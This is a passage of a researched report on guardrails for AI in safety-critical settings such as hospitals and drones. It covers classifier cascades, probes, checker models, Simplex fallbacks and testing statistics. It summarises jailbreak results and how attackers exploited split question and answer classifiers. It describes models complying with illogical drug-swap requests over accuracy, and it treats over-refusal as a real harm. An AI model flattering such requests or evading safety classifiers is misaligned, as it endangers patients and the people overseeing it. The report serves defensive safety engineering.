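Classifiers can do much better than instructions, but running a good one on every message is expensive. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

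That system had one classifier for the question and another for the answer. Attackers could exploit this by getting answers that looked harmless without the question. The same weakness matters in a hospital even without an attacker, because "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer to a question about bringing flowers but could be fatal in reply to one about doubling a dose. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that processes the question and answer together. It was more robust but used about 50% more compute.

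Arranging two classifiers in a cascade reduces the compute needed. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because users don't notice them. In one such system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the first uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, about 77% of which is used by the first classifier.

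Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the first stage cheaper still, with a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe takes the activations x at one point in the text and calculates

score = σ(w · x + b)

where developers learn the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed x, so the probe needs hardly any extra work. During training, the developers average the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot condemn a whole conversation.

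The finished system uses a probe for the first stage and a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation required. In a month on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic also paid people to attack each design. The table shows how many high-risk weaknesses they found, defined as attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

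| Design | Weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier first, accurate one second | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Probe first, probe and classifier second | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

The first row is clearly the worst, but the counts in the other rows are so small that their order could be due to chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the trials. Expert attackers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found a method that worked against the third design across the forbidden questions.

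Google's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), differs in that it sets two thresholds for a probe that detects requests for help with cyber-attacks. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and consults a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only for those in between, which were about 8% of cases. The combination made fewer errors than the large model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the error bars are wide.

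Kramár and colleagues had most trouble with long texts. If a simple probe scores ten alarming tokens at 1 and all others at 0, the average score is 0.1 for a message of 100 tokens but 0.001 for a patient record of 10,000 tokens, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch. They instead use the highest score in the text, or the highest average over a short stretch. This helped with long texts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

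*Exstill* (2026) points out a weakness of every cascade, which is that the strong classifier receives only what the lower-compute one flags. If the first stage flags 90 of 100 dangerous exchanges and the second stops 95% of those, the system stops about 86. Even a perfect second stage would stop only 90. *Exstill* also notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its most thorough check asynchronously, which keeps answers fast but means that a user may have the answer before the check is complete. That can work for spotting repeated misuse, but it is no use if a nurse has already injected a dose based on the answer.

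A hospital group should therefore copy the close inspection but not necessarily the cascade. Providers use cascades because they handle enormous traffic. The group has only 2,000 dose checks a day, so it can run its best classifier on every one and wait for the result. It may be unable to use probes anyway, because customers who reach a model through a provider's service generally cannot access its activations.

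Anthropic's catch rates do not apply to urgency advice either. They apply to people who deliberately seek forbidden knowledge, whereas the patient with the tight chest asks an honest question and may get a wrong answer. A classifier for urgency advice has to recognise that mistake, which takes medical judgement, while a weapons classifier has to recognise a topic.

### Approved sources and providers' conditions

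Approved documents can improve a model's answers, as the comparisons of legal research tools suggested. But a hospital product also adds documents that nobody has approved to its requests. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that, in a test of nine leading models with more than a million prompts, models repeated false medical claims that researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes. A real discharge letter could contain a similar error, such as a wrong dose. The group can label protocols and patient records differently in the prompt, but the model still processes both as text. For doses, a program should look up the limit directly in the drug reference.

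Providers add their own conditions for medical and legal uses. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, do not allow customers to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy goes further for consumer products in fields such as healthcare and law. A qualified professional must review the model's advice before it reaches the consumer, who must be told that AI was involved.

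These conditions affect the four uses differently. A lawyer who reads each contract before the administration signs it probably satisfies both policies, and a nurse already reads the result of each dose check. The urgency advice is more difficult, because if the app answers a patient at home and no clinician reads the answer first, the group would break Anthropic's rule and would have to explain to OpenAI how this meets the requirement for "appropriate involvement". As a safety control, a usage policy is no stronger than the rules on the noticeboard, since it can make the group liable but does not stop a wrong answer.

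### When the checker makes the same mistake

The group might use a second model to check every answer. Suppose the general model makes 100 dangerous errors in a year, and the checker catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If the two models fail independently, 10 errors get through. But if the checker shares 40 of the errors, such as a wrong maximum dose that both models learnt from the same web page, it approves all 40. It also misses 6 of the other 60, so 46 get through.

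If s is the share of errors that all the checkers have in common with the model, c the catch rate for the rest, and k the number of checkers, the number that get through is

100 × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)^k)

| Errors that get through, out of 100 | None shared | 20 shared | 40 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10 | 28 | 46 |
| Two checkers | 1 | 21 | 41 |
| Three checkers | 0.1 | 20 | 40 |

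With 40 shared errors, adding a second checker of the same kind saves only about 5 people from a dangerous answer, and adding a third saves hardly anyone. Halving the number of shared errors saves far more people than adding these checkers.

A checker built on the same model has the same weights, so it is likely to repeat many of the model's errors. The model's first answer can also influence the check if the checker reads it.

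Buying the checker from another provider helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared hundreds of models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Because these were mostly examination questions, 60% is not the value of s for a dose check, but it suggests that s is well above zero.

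Models can share an error even when they all have the knowledge to avoid it. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports an experiment with three models from OpenAI and two from Meta. The researchers first confirmed that all five could match brand names of drugs with their generic names. When the researchers then made 50 illogical requests, the models overwhelmingly complied. For example, Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, but one request was for a note telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead.

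All five models therefore shared a fault, but a well-designed check might catch it even with the same model. A checker given only the question "Are these the same drug?" has no misguided request to comply with, and the experiment showed that the models could answer that question correctly. A same-model check is useful against this kind of error as long as it uses a new question and leaves out the original request, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learnt.

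In some real systems, one layer catches some of what another misses. Anthropic found that its probe and its separate classifier catch different things, even though the probe works on the model's own activations. In the mental-health chatbot Ash, the conversational model caught most of the cases that the safety classifier had missed, perhaps partly because the two had different tasks.

The group can measure s for its own dose check only if it tests the checker on errors that the general model really made. It should collect these errors, have pharmacists confirm them, and count how many the checker approves. Many teams instead plant errors, such as an extra zero, in good answers. The model itself would rarely make such errors, so the checker will usually catch them and seem independent.

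Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, do not think anyone can currently give strong assurance for an AI component itself, so they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems. The first guard may use AI, but a simpler or different system should guard that one, and so on until the last guard is a conventional program that engineers can fully assure.

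Suppose the group adds a table of maximum doses after the single checker. The table would miss 3 of the 46 errors that got past the checker, because they come from a wrong weight in the patient's chart and the table uses the same weight. If it catches 90% of the other 43, about 7 errors remain in total, compared with 41 if the group adds a second language model instead.

This works for doses because errors are clearly defined and the order arrives as a form. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards need AI just to perceive what is going on, as a self-driving car does to find other vehicles. A guard for urgency advice would similarly have to understand what the patient wrote. A table can't do that, so there is no obvious way to end the chain of guards for use (c) with a conventional one.

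### Wrongly blocked answers are failures too

The group could tighten every guardrail until hardly any dangerous answer gets through. A blocked answer is only annoying in a chat about recipes, but in a critical use it can injure someone, like the refused command to stop the car. If a classifier withholds all medical advice and the patient with the tight chest reads "I can't help with that", she may conclude that there is nothing to worry about and go to bed. The hazard table should give that failure the same severity and the same chance of being caught as a wrong answer.

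At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newer system, a service would wrongly refuse 500 of every million harmless requests. The older system's extra 0.38% would be 3,800 per million. A hospital should expect a higher rate, because most of Anthropic's traffic has nothing to do with weapons, whereas every message to the urgency advice service is about somebody's health. Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with cyber-attacks, where harmful requests closely resemble valuable ones from people who defend computers.

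False alarms also add up when several guardrails run in a row. If each of three checkers wrongly blocks 2% of good answers, independently of the others, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. With 2,000 dose checks a day, that means nearly 120 false alarms. A dose ten times too high occurs about once a month, so nurses would see about 3,500 false alarms for each real one and would soon learn to click past the warning. The dose check's level B depends on nurses' attention, so a stricter guardrail can make the use more critical if it leads nurses to ignore warnings.

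Each guardrail in a critical use therefore needs two limits, one on how many dangerous answers it lets through and one on how many good answers it blocks. The group must also decide what happens after a block, because showing the user nothing is rarely the safest outcome.

### Tiers for the four uses

A tier is a fixed set of guardrails for all uses at a given level. The tier shown below assumes that visitors choose topics with buttons, because free text would move the visitors' chatbot to level D.

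| | Visitors' questions (QM) | Letters (A) | Dose check (B) | Urgency advice (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone | Staff with a login | Nurses with a login | Registered patients, with the emergency number always visible |
| Instructions | Stay on the chosen topic | Safety reminder | Safety reminder | Safety reminder |
| Sources | Hospital website | Patient's record | Drug reference and chart | Triage protocols |
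| Check of the request | Buttons | Provider's filter | Form rejects a missing weight | Fixed list of danger signs, then a classifier |
| Check of the answer | Provider's filter | Program compares drugs and doses with the record | Table of maximum doses | Classifier and a second model, on every answer |
| After a block | Switchboard number | Staff member corrects the letter | "NOT CHECKED", with the reason | Nurse takes over at once |

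For contracts, a login, the provider's filter and a lawyer are enough. As with a monitor, each guardrail the group relies on needs evidence to the level of the use it protects. Engineers can build the dose table to level B with ordinary methods, but they cannot do this for the classifier and second model at level D.

Suppose ten patients a day describe a real emergency, and the model gives dangerous advice in one emergency out of 1,000. Without guardrails, it would give three or four dangerous answers a year. If the guardrails stop 95% of them, as Anthropic's first classifiers did with attacks, one gets through about every five and a half years. But if the guardrails miss 40% of the dangerous answers because they make the same errors as the model, and stop 95% of the rest, about three get through every two years. To do better, the group needs controls that don't rely on a language model's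 judgement, such as fixed limits or a nurse's decision.

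## Limits and human decisions that do not depend on the model

The hospital group can use the model only for recommendations and leave the decisions to something else. For example, the model might recommend approving a dose, while a short program or a pharmacist decides whether the nurse may give it. The group then needs its strictest evidence for the program or the pharmacist, which is much easier to get than strict evidence for the model's weights. This is the strongest way to separate assurance in a system built on a general model, but it only works if people can say in advance what a safe action would be.

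### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Sha's paper, gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new controller and an older, secondary one based on the 747's.

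Sorting a list is a simple case. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, while a slow one is easy to prove. The computer runs the fast program, then checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the result fails the check, the computer runs the slow program on a saved copy of the list.

A drone needs a different check because no quick test can show whether a steering command is the right one. Engineers instead check whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. If it could, even a poor command is acceptable.

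Suppose a general model flies a small winged drone. If the drone flies too slowly, it stalls, which means that its wings lose lift and it drops. A Simplex design to prevent this has five parts:

1. **Capable controller.** The model plans the route and sets the speed. Nobody has to prove that it does this well.
2. **Simple safe controller.** A short program levels the wings, lowers the nose and adds power. Engineers can analyse everything it does.
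3. **Monitor.** Another short program reads the airspeed ten times a second.
4. **Switching condition.** If the airspeed falls below a set limit, the safe controller takes over.
5. **Recovery.** The model gets control back only after the airspeed has stayed well above the limit for, say, five seconds. Otherwise control could flip back and forth. After three takeovers, the safe controller flies the drone home.

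The limit has to be higher than the stall speed, because the drone keeps slowing down while the safe controller takes effect:

switching speed = stall speed + (fastest loss of speed × reaction time) + sensor error

If the drone stalls at 15 metres per second, can lose 2 metres per second of speed every second, takes one second to react and has a sensor error of up to 1 metre per second, the limit is 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 metres per second.

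This limit is only safe in level flight. The wings carry more load in a turn, and at a bank angle of 60 degrees the stall speed rises to about 21 metres per second. The drone could then stall before the monitor reacted. The engineers could stop the model from banking more than 30 degrees and raise the limit to just over 19 metres per second. They also need a minimum height, because lowering the nose close to the ground would cause a crash. Most of the work in a Simplex design is finding such conditions, and the proof covers only the ones the engineers thought of.

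The monitor also needs reliable measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a permitted airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect whether the aircraft has left that airspace, so engineers can fully assure the monitor. A self-driving car has no such instrument for recognising pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and later as a bicycle. A monitor that relied on those classifications would have been subject to the same errors.

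Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need to recognise other traffic.

### A dose limit as the switching condition

In the hospital group's dose check, the general model is the capable controller. It reads the order and the chart, including the notes, and recommends approving or questioning the dose. The monitor is the program with the table of maximum doses by drug, weight and kidney function. If an order exceeds the limit or lacks a value the program needs, the safe action is to hold the dose until a pharmacist reviews it. The model can add its own objections, but it cannot release a dose the program has held.

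Suppose a doctor prescribes enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a patient who weighs 70 kg. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, so the table allows 140 mg a day. If the patient's kidneys work very poorly, the drug stays in the body longer, so the table allows only 70 mg a day. In each case below, the model wrongly recommends approval.

| Order | What the program does |
|---|---|
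| 700 mg twice a day, ten times the intended dose | Holds it |
| 70 mg twice a day, very poor kidney function | Holds it, because the limit is 70 mg a day |
| 70 mg twice a day, kidney function missing from the chart | Holds it and asks for the value |
| 70 mg twice a day for a patient with a bleeding ulcer | Lets it through |
| 25 mg of hydralazine, for blood pressure, when the patient needed 25 mg of hydroxyzine, for itching | Lets it through |

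The program catches the tenfold overdose every time, whatever the model recommends. It cannot catch the last error, because 25 mg is an ordinary dose of both drugs. The group could add a rule that every drug must match a diagnosis on the chart. That would stop the hydralazine in most patients, but not in one who also has high blood pressure.

Suppose the model wrongly approves 100 dangerous orders a year, of which 70 exceed a dose limit and 30 do not. A program that blocks every order above the limit would still let the other 30 through. If the group can accept only one dangerous order a year, the model and the nurses have to prevent the other 29. The group can therefore assure each hazard in the dose check separately. It needs only evidence about the program for doses above the limit, but it still needs evidence about the model, the nurses or both for orders of a plausible but wrong drug.

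Holding a dose is not always safe either. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes, and waiting for a pharmacist could kill her. The group needs a short list of emergency drugs that nurses can give under a written protocol, without waiting for the check.

### Carrying the pattern over to general models

Several proposals from 2026 extend this pattern to general models. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that a system needs more formal structure as it gains freedom to act. Even when another program checks the model's outputs, they treat those outputs as proposals that a separate set of decision rules must govern. They would give a system more autonomy only if each safety requirement had a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to receive reports of problems. For the dose check, these could be the number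 of held orders per shift, a switch to manual checking if that number doubles, and the pharmacist on duty. Their article is conceptual and does not test such a system in operation.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* applies the idea to conversation. It defines the replies that a guardrail may let through as

A_safe(s) = all replies a for which f(s, a, ξ) is in S_safe, whatever ξ is

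Here s is the state of the conversation, f gives the state that follows a reply, ξ stands for everything the system cannot control, such as the user's reaction, and S_safe is the set of acceptable states. For the drone, engineers can work out f from physics and put limits on ξ, such as the strongest gust of wind. For the woman with the tight chest, nobody has a function f that predicts whether she calls an ambulance or goes to bed after reading the reply.

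The researchers therefore approximate it with their Grounded Observer system. One component proposes a reply, and another scores the reply against a set of rules before the user receives it. In one example, the user's frustration is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rule requires the reply to score at least 0.50 for empathy. The proposed reply scores 0.21, a shortfall of 0.29. If the rule tolerates a shortfall of only 0.05, the observer rejects the reply and either requests another or sends a prewritten one.

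The researchers have used versions of the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. In the small-talk study, prompts alone did not stop the model from drifting back to offering information and help, but the observer kept the conversation casual. The researchers state that the system gives no absolute guarantee, because it can only estimate the state of a conversation and because social norms are hard to turn into measurable rules. As a possible extension, they suggest simulating the user's next few messages before sending a reply.

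The proposal closest to Sha's design is the assurance stack in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026). One of the paper's 14 authors is Sanjoy Baruah, who helped develop adaptive mixed criticality. In the stack, general models help turn camera images and other data into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions. Conventional tools then check plans against this description. While the system runs, a monitor can reject a single action or hand control to a verified safe controller. The monitor can also restrict what the system does as uncertainty about its surroundings increases.

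The stack would also help with updates. If developers could show that a new version of the model meets the same contract with the rest of the system, they would not have to verify everything again.

However, the stack is a research agenda, and its hardest parts remain unproved. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, the car can still hit her even when every check is correct. Thresholds that engineers derive from tests are evidence about past behaviour, not a formal guarantee. The researchers' open problems also include writing complete safety requirements and combining proofs, test results and field data into one claim about the whole system. A drone's airspeed limit avoids most of these problems because a conventional sensor measures it directly.

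### Guidance for industrial control systems

CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guidance covers the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves, in waterworks, power stations and similar plants. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

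The guidance accepts some uses of AI in industry. It describes smaller predictive models as typical near the machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault, and language models as typical in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. It also recommends that operators first check whether an established technology would do the job. Those that use AI should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

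For the water company that summarises its night alarms with a general model, this means that the model can receive alarms but cannot send commands back, and that the original alarm panel has to stay. The guidance does not make clear whether such a summary counts as a safety decision. However, its table of risks includes false information that leads people to run equipment unsafely, so keeping a person in charge does not remove the risk.

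The guidance is voluntary, and language models have improved a lot since its publication. A lower rate of invented facts weakens one of its arguments. But the guidance also warns that it is hard to trace why a model gave an answer and that AI may be too slow for control systems with strict timing. Higher accuracy does not resolve either concern.

### Human sign-off has a failure rate

Human review fails at some rate, like any other safety control, yet organisations often treat the risk as under control once a person must approve each output. The Uber car had a safety driver whose job was to take over in an emergency. US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

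People who review AI outputs also tend to become less careful as the outputs improve. CISA's guidance warns that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook critical information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills they need to work without it. In the hospital group, a tenfold overdose occurs about once in 60,000 orders. A nurse who gives 20 doses a day would encounter one about every 14 years. If the model catches nine out of ten, she would encounter a wrongly approved one about every 136 years. Most nurses will therefore never see the error they are supposed to catch, and after years of correct approvals they will expect the next one to be correct too.

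A better model can therefore make the whole system less safe. The numbers below are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous approvals per 10,000 orders | 100 | 50 |
| Share that nurses miss | 5% | 40% |
| Dangerous doses that reach patients | 5 | 20 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but the nurses trust it so much that four times as many dangerous doses get through. Halving the model's errors has no benefit once the share of errors that nurses miss doubles from 5% to 10%.

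The group can measure this share. Pharmacists collect orders that the model actually approved by mistake and mix them with many ordinary orders for invented patients on a training system. Half of the nurses see the model's recommendation and half do not. If the first group misses more errors, the difference measures over-reliance. Suppose the nurses who see the recommendation let 10 of 100 dangerous orders through. The true share is then probably between 5% and 18%, assuming that the cases are independent. That is too uncertain to confirm the C2 rating in the hazard table, which depends on nurses catching at least 90% of errors. The share may also be higher in real work, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

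The way the product presents the model's answer probably matters too. A nurse who reads "approved" first has to find a reason to disagree. If she has to enter the dose she expects before seeing the model's answer, she forms her own judgement first and can easily spot a mismatch. This takes longer, so the group might require it only for the most dangerous drugs. CISA's guidance similarly recommends that operators in industrial plants learn to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses.

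Lawyers face the same problem when they sign a court filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, signing made the lawyers responsible but did not show that anyone had checked the six invented decisions. A law firm could instead require somebody to open every cited decision in a court database and record having done so. Others can check whether this step was done, just as they can check whether someone compared a dose with a table. Judging whether the argument serves the client still depends on the lawyer's skill and attention.

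### Utah's staged sign-off for acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians' review loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Physician's role | What the review can do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Prevent an error |
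| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards | Correct an error after the patient has the prescription |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Estimate how often errors happen |

Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This fixed limit probably protects patients more than the later reviews do, because it rules out the most dangerous drugs whatever the model recommends. It does not rule out a plausible but wrong choice, such as an acne cream that is unsafe in pregnancy for a patient who has not mentioned she is pregnant, or an acne treatment for a rash that is not acne.

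The reviews provide limited evidence about rare errors. If physicians found no serious error in the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. Suppose the system later issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which is dangerous, and a physician checks a sample of 50 each week. The sample would include a dangerous prescription only about once every 20 weeks. That detection rate may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but not for a blood thinner.

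The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds legal limits. It lasts twelve months, covers only the services in Nolla's proposal and is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but it cannot prevent any particular error.

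Utah had already tried staged review for a use with greater risks. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions there for chronic conditions such as diabetes. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a plan in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, while complex cases go to clinicians automatically. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

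Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system's decisions generally agreed with physicians' judgement over five months. These first results, published in May, do not settle the dispute, because the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, who were reviewing the system's work. Their agreement is weak evidence if they saw the system's answer before judging the case. Utah has since started an independent review.

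Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs replace continuous human review with occasional review. The objection is strongest when review loosens based on the number of patients alone. A hospital group that copied the design should also set an error rate above which it returns to the previous stage, and repeat the first stage whenever the provider changes the model.

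### Which uses have a safe action to fall back on

A fixed limit or a human decision can take over from the model only if there is a safe action to take and a reliable way to tell when to take it. The uses differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Use | Safe action | Can a simple check trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone | Level the wings, lower the nose, add power | Yes, from airspeed, bank angle and height |
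| Dose check | Hold the dose and call a pharmacist, except in emergencies | Yes for doses above the limit, no for a plausible wrong drug |
| Acne prescription | Refer the patient to a physician | Yes for drugs outside the list, no for a wrong diagnosis |
| Letters, contracts and court filings | Do not send the document yet | Yes for doses and invented citations, no for omissions and poor arguments |
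| Summary of a waterworks' alarms | Use the original panel | Yes, if the panel raises its own alarms |
| Visitors' questions | Show a fixed page or the switchboard number | Yes with buttons, no with free text |
| Urgency advice to a patient at home | None that suits every patient | No |

The urgency advice has no safe fallback, because sending every patient to the emergency department does harm, and so does showing no advice. No instrument measures how ill a patient at home is, so a monitor would have to interpret the patient's words, as the model does.

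The group could use a questionnaire with fixed answers to set the lowest level of urgency that the app may show, and allow the model only to raise it. A model error could then never send home anyone whom the questionnaire would have sent to hospital. But if the woman with the tight chest selects "indigestion", the questionnaire sets a low level and her safety still depends on the model.

Her remaining protection is a nurse who speaks to every patient before the app advises them to stay at home. The nurse should ask her own questions before she reads the model's recommendation, and the group would have to measure how many emergencies the nurse misses. At five minutes each, 200 such patients a day would take about 17 hours of nursing time. The model could still collect symptoms and send people to hospital without waiting for the nurse.

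## Testing each use to its own standard

The questionnaire and the nurse make patients less dependent on the model, but the hospital group still has to find out how often its urgency advice misses an emergency. Testing the model on letters or the café's opening hours won't show this, so the group needs to test the urgency advice separately, on enough emergencies to estimate the miss rate.

### What a test result is evidence for

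A test result applies to one version of a model, in one configuration, answering one mix of requests. The configuration includes the system prompt, documents, guardrails and serving software. Changing any of these can change the answers, so the group reruns its critical tests after every change. Versions can also become unavailable while researchers are still studying them. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested 15 general models in March 2026 (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). In August they tried to repeat 17 requests that had failed, but they could not repeat six because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used.

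The mix of requests can determine a model's score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of urgency in 89% of answers. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. In a service where one patient in 200 has an emergency, that program would score 0.5%, and a program that sent nobody would score 99.5%. Emergencies therefore need a separate result.

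Large numbers of ordinary conversations are a poor substitute for testing a safety-critical use directly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that the share of health answers with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. The company monitors billions of messages a week, so its data are good evidence about common errors. But suppose one chat in ten million comes from someone playing down a heart attack. A billion chats would contain about 100 such people. Even if the model advised all 100 correctly, its true miss rate for them could still be almost 3%. Because patients who die after a bad answer can't report it, the provider would also struggle to find those 100 chats.

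### How many tests a claim needs

Let p be the probability that the model fails a single test. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the group needs so many tests that a model with a failure rate of p would pass them all at most one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

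n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. The last column of the table again assumes that ten patients a day describe a real emergency to the app.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests without a failure | At one test a second | At ten real emergencies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes | 30 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours | 8 years |
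| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3.5 days | 82 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 95 years | About 820,000 years |

If the model fails once, the group needs more tests to support the same claim. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, for example, the group needs 299 tests with no failures or 473 with one.

The formula also shows that a perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence of a low miss rate. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker recommended a phone call with a nurse instead of the emergency department for one of them, a dangerous eye condition. Even with five successes out of five, each chatbot's true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

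The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Asking about the same heart attack in 299 slightly different ways does not give 299 independent tests, because a model that misjudges one version will probably misjudge many of them. Tests are representative if they resemble the messages patients will send, in the same proportions. A computer can generate three billion messages, but the result would then apply to simulated patients, who may differ from real ones. Somebody also has to recognise each failure. It is easy to see that a dose is above a limit, but hard to tell whether a paragraph is wrong to reassure a patient about chest pain.

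### Why testing cannot reach the strictest levels

Engineers met this limit before general models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and showed that measuring such a rate would take far more testing than is feasible. They also considered a shortcut in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and engineers multiply the versions' small failure rates. This is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. The group would face the same problem if it multiplied the miss rates of a model and its checker.

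Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers know only that a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about one half. On that record alone, an urgency app that has handled 1,000 emergencies correctly has roughly even odds of handling the next 1,000 correctly. Other evidence, such as a careful analysis of the design, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify confidence in the highest levels of dependability.

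Engineers can analyse the code of aircraft software, and the group can analyse its table of maximum doses in the same way, so it does not depend on statistics for the table. It has no comparable analysis of a general model's weights. A few thousand good test cases could support a claim that the urgency advice misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, but the group would need controls outside the model to justify a much stricter claim.

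### The ChatGPT Health study in detail

The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health is the best-known attempt to measure urgency advice, and its design and the criticisms of it are useful to anybody planning another. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, for 60 cases in total. Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each case. Half of the cases had a single right level, and in the other half two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

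The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether something such as insurance or transport made care hard to get, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This gave 16 conditions and 960 answers. They collected each answer once, in a new conversation, between 9 and 11 January 2026, when the product was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model. The product had to choose one of four levels from a single message.

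The table covers the cases with one right level.

| Right level | Answers | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% too urgent, though none sent the patient to the emergency department |
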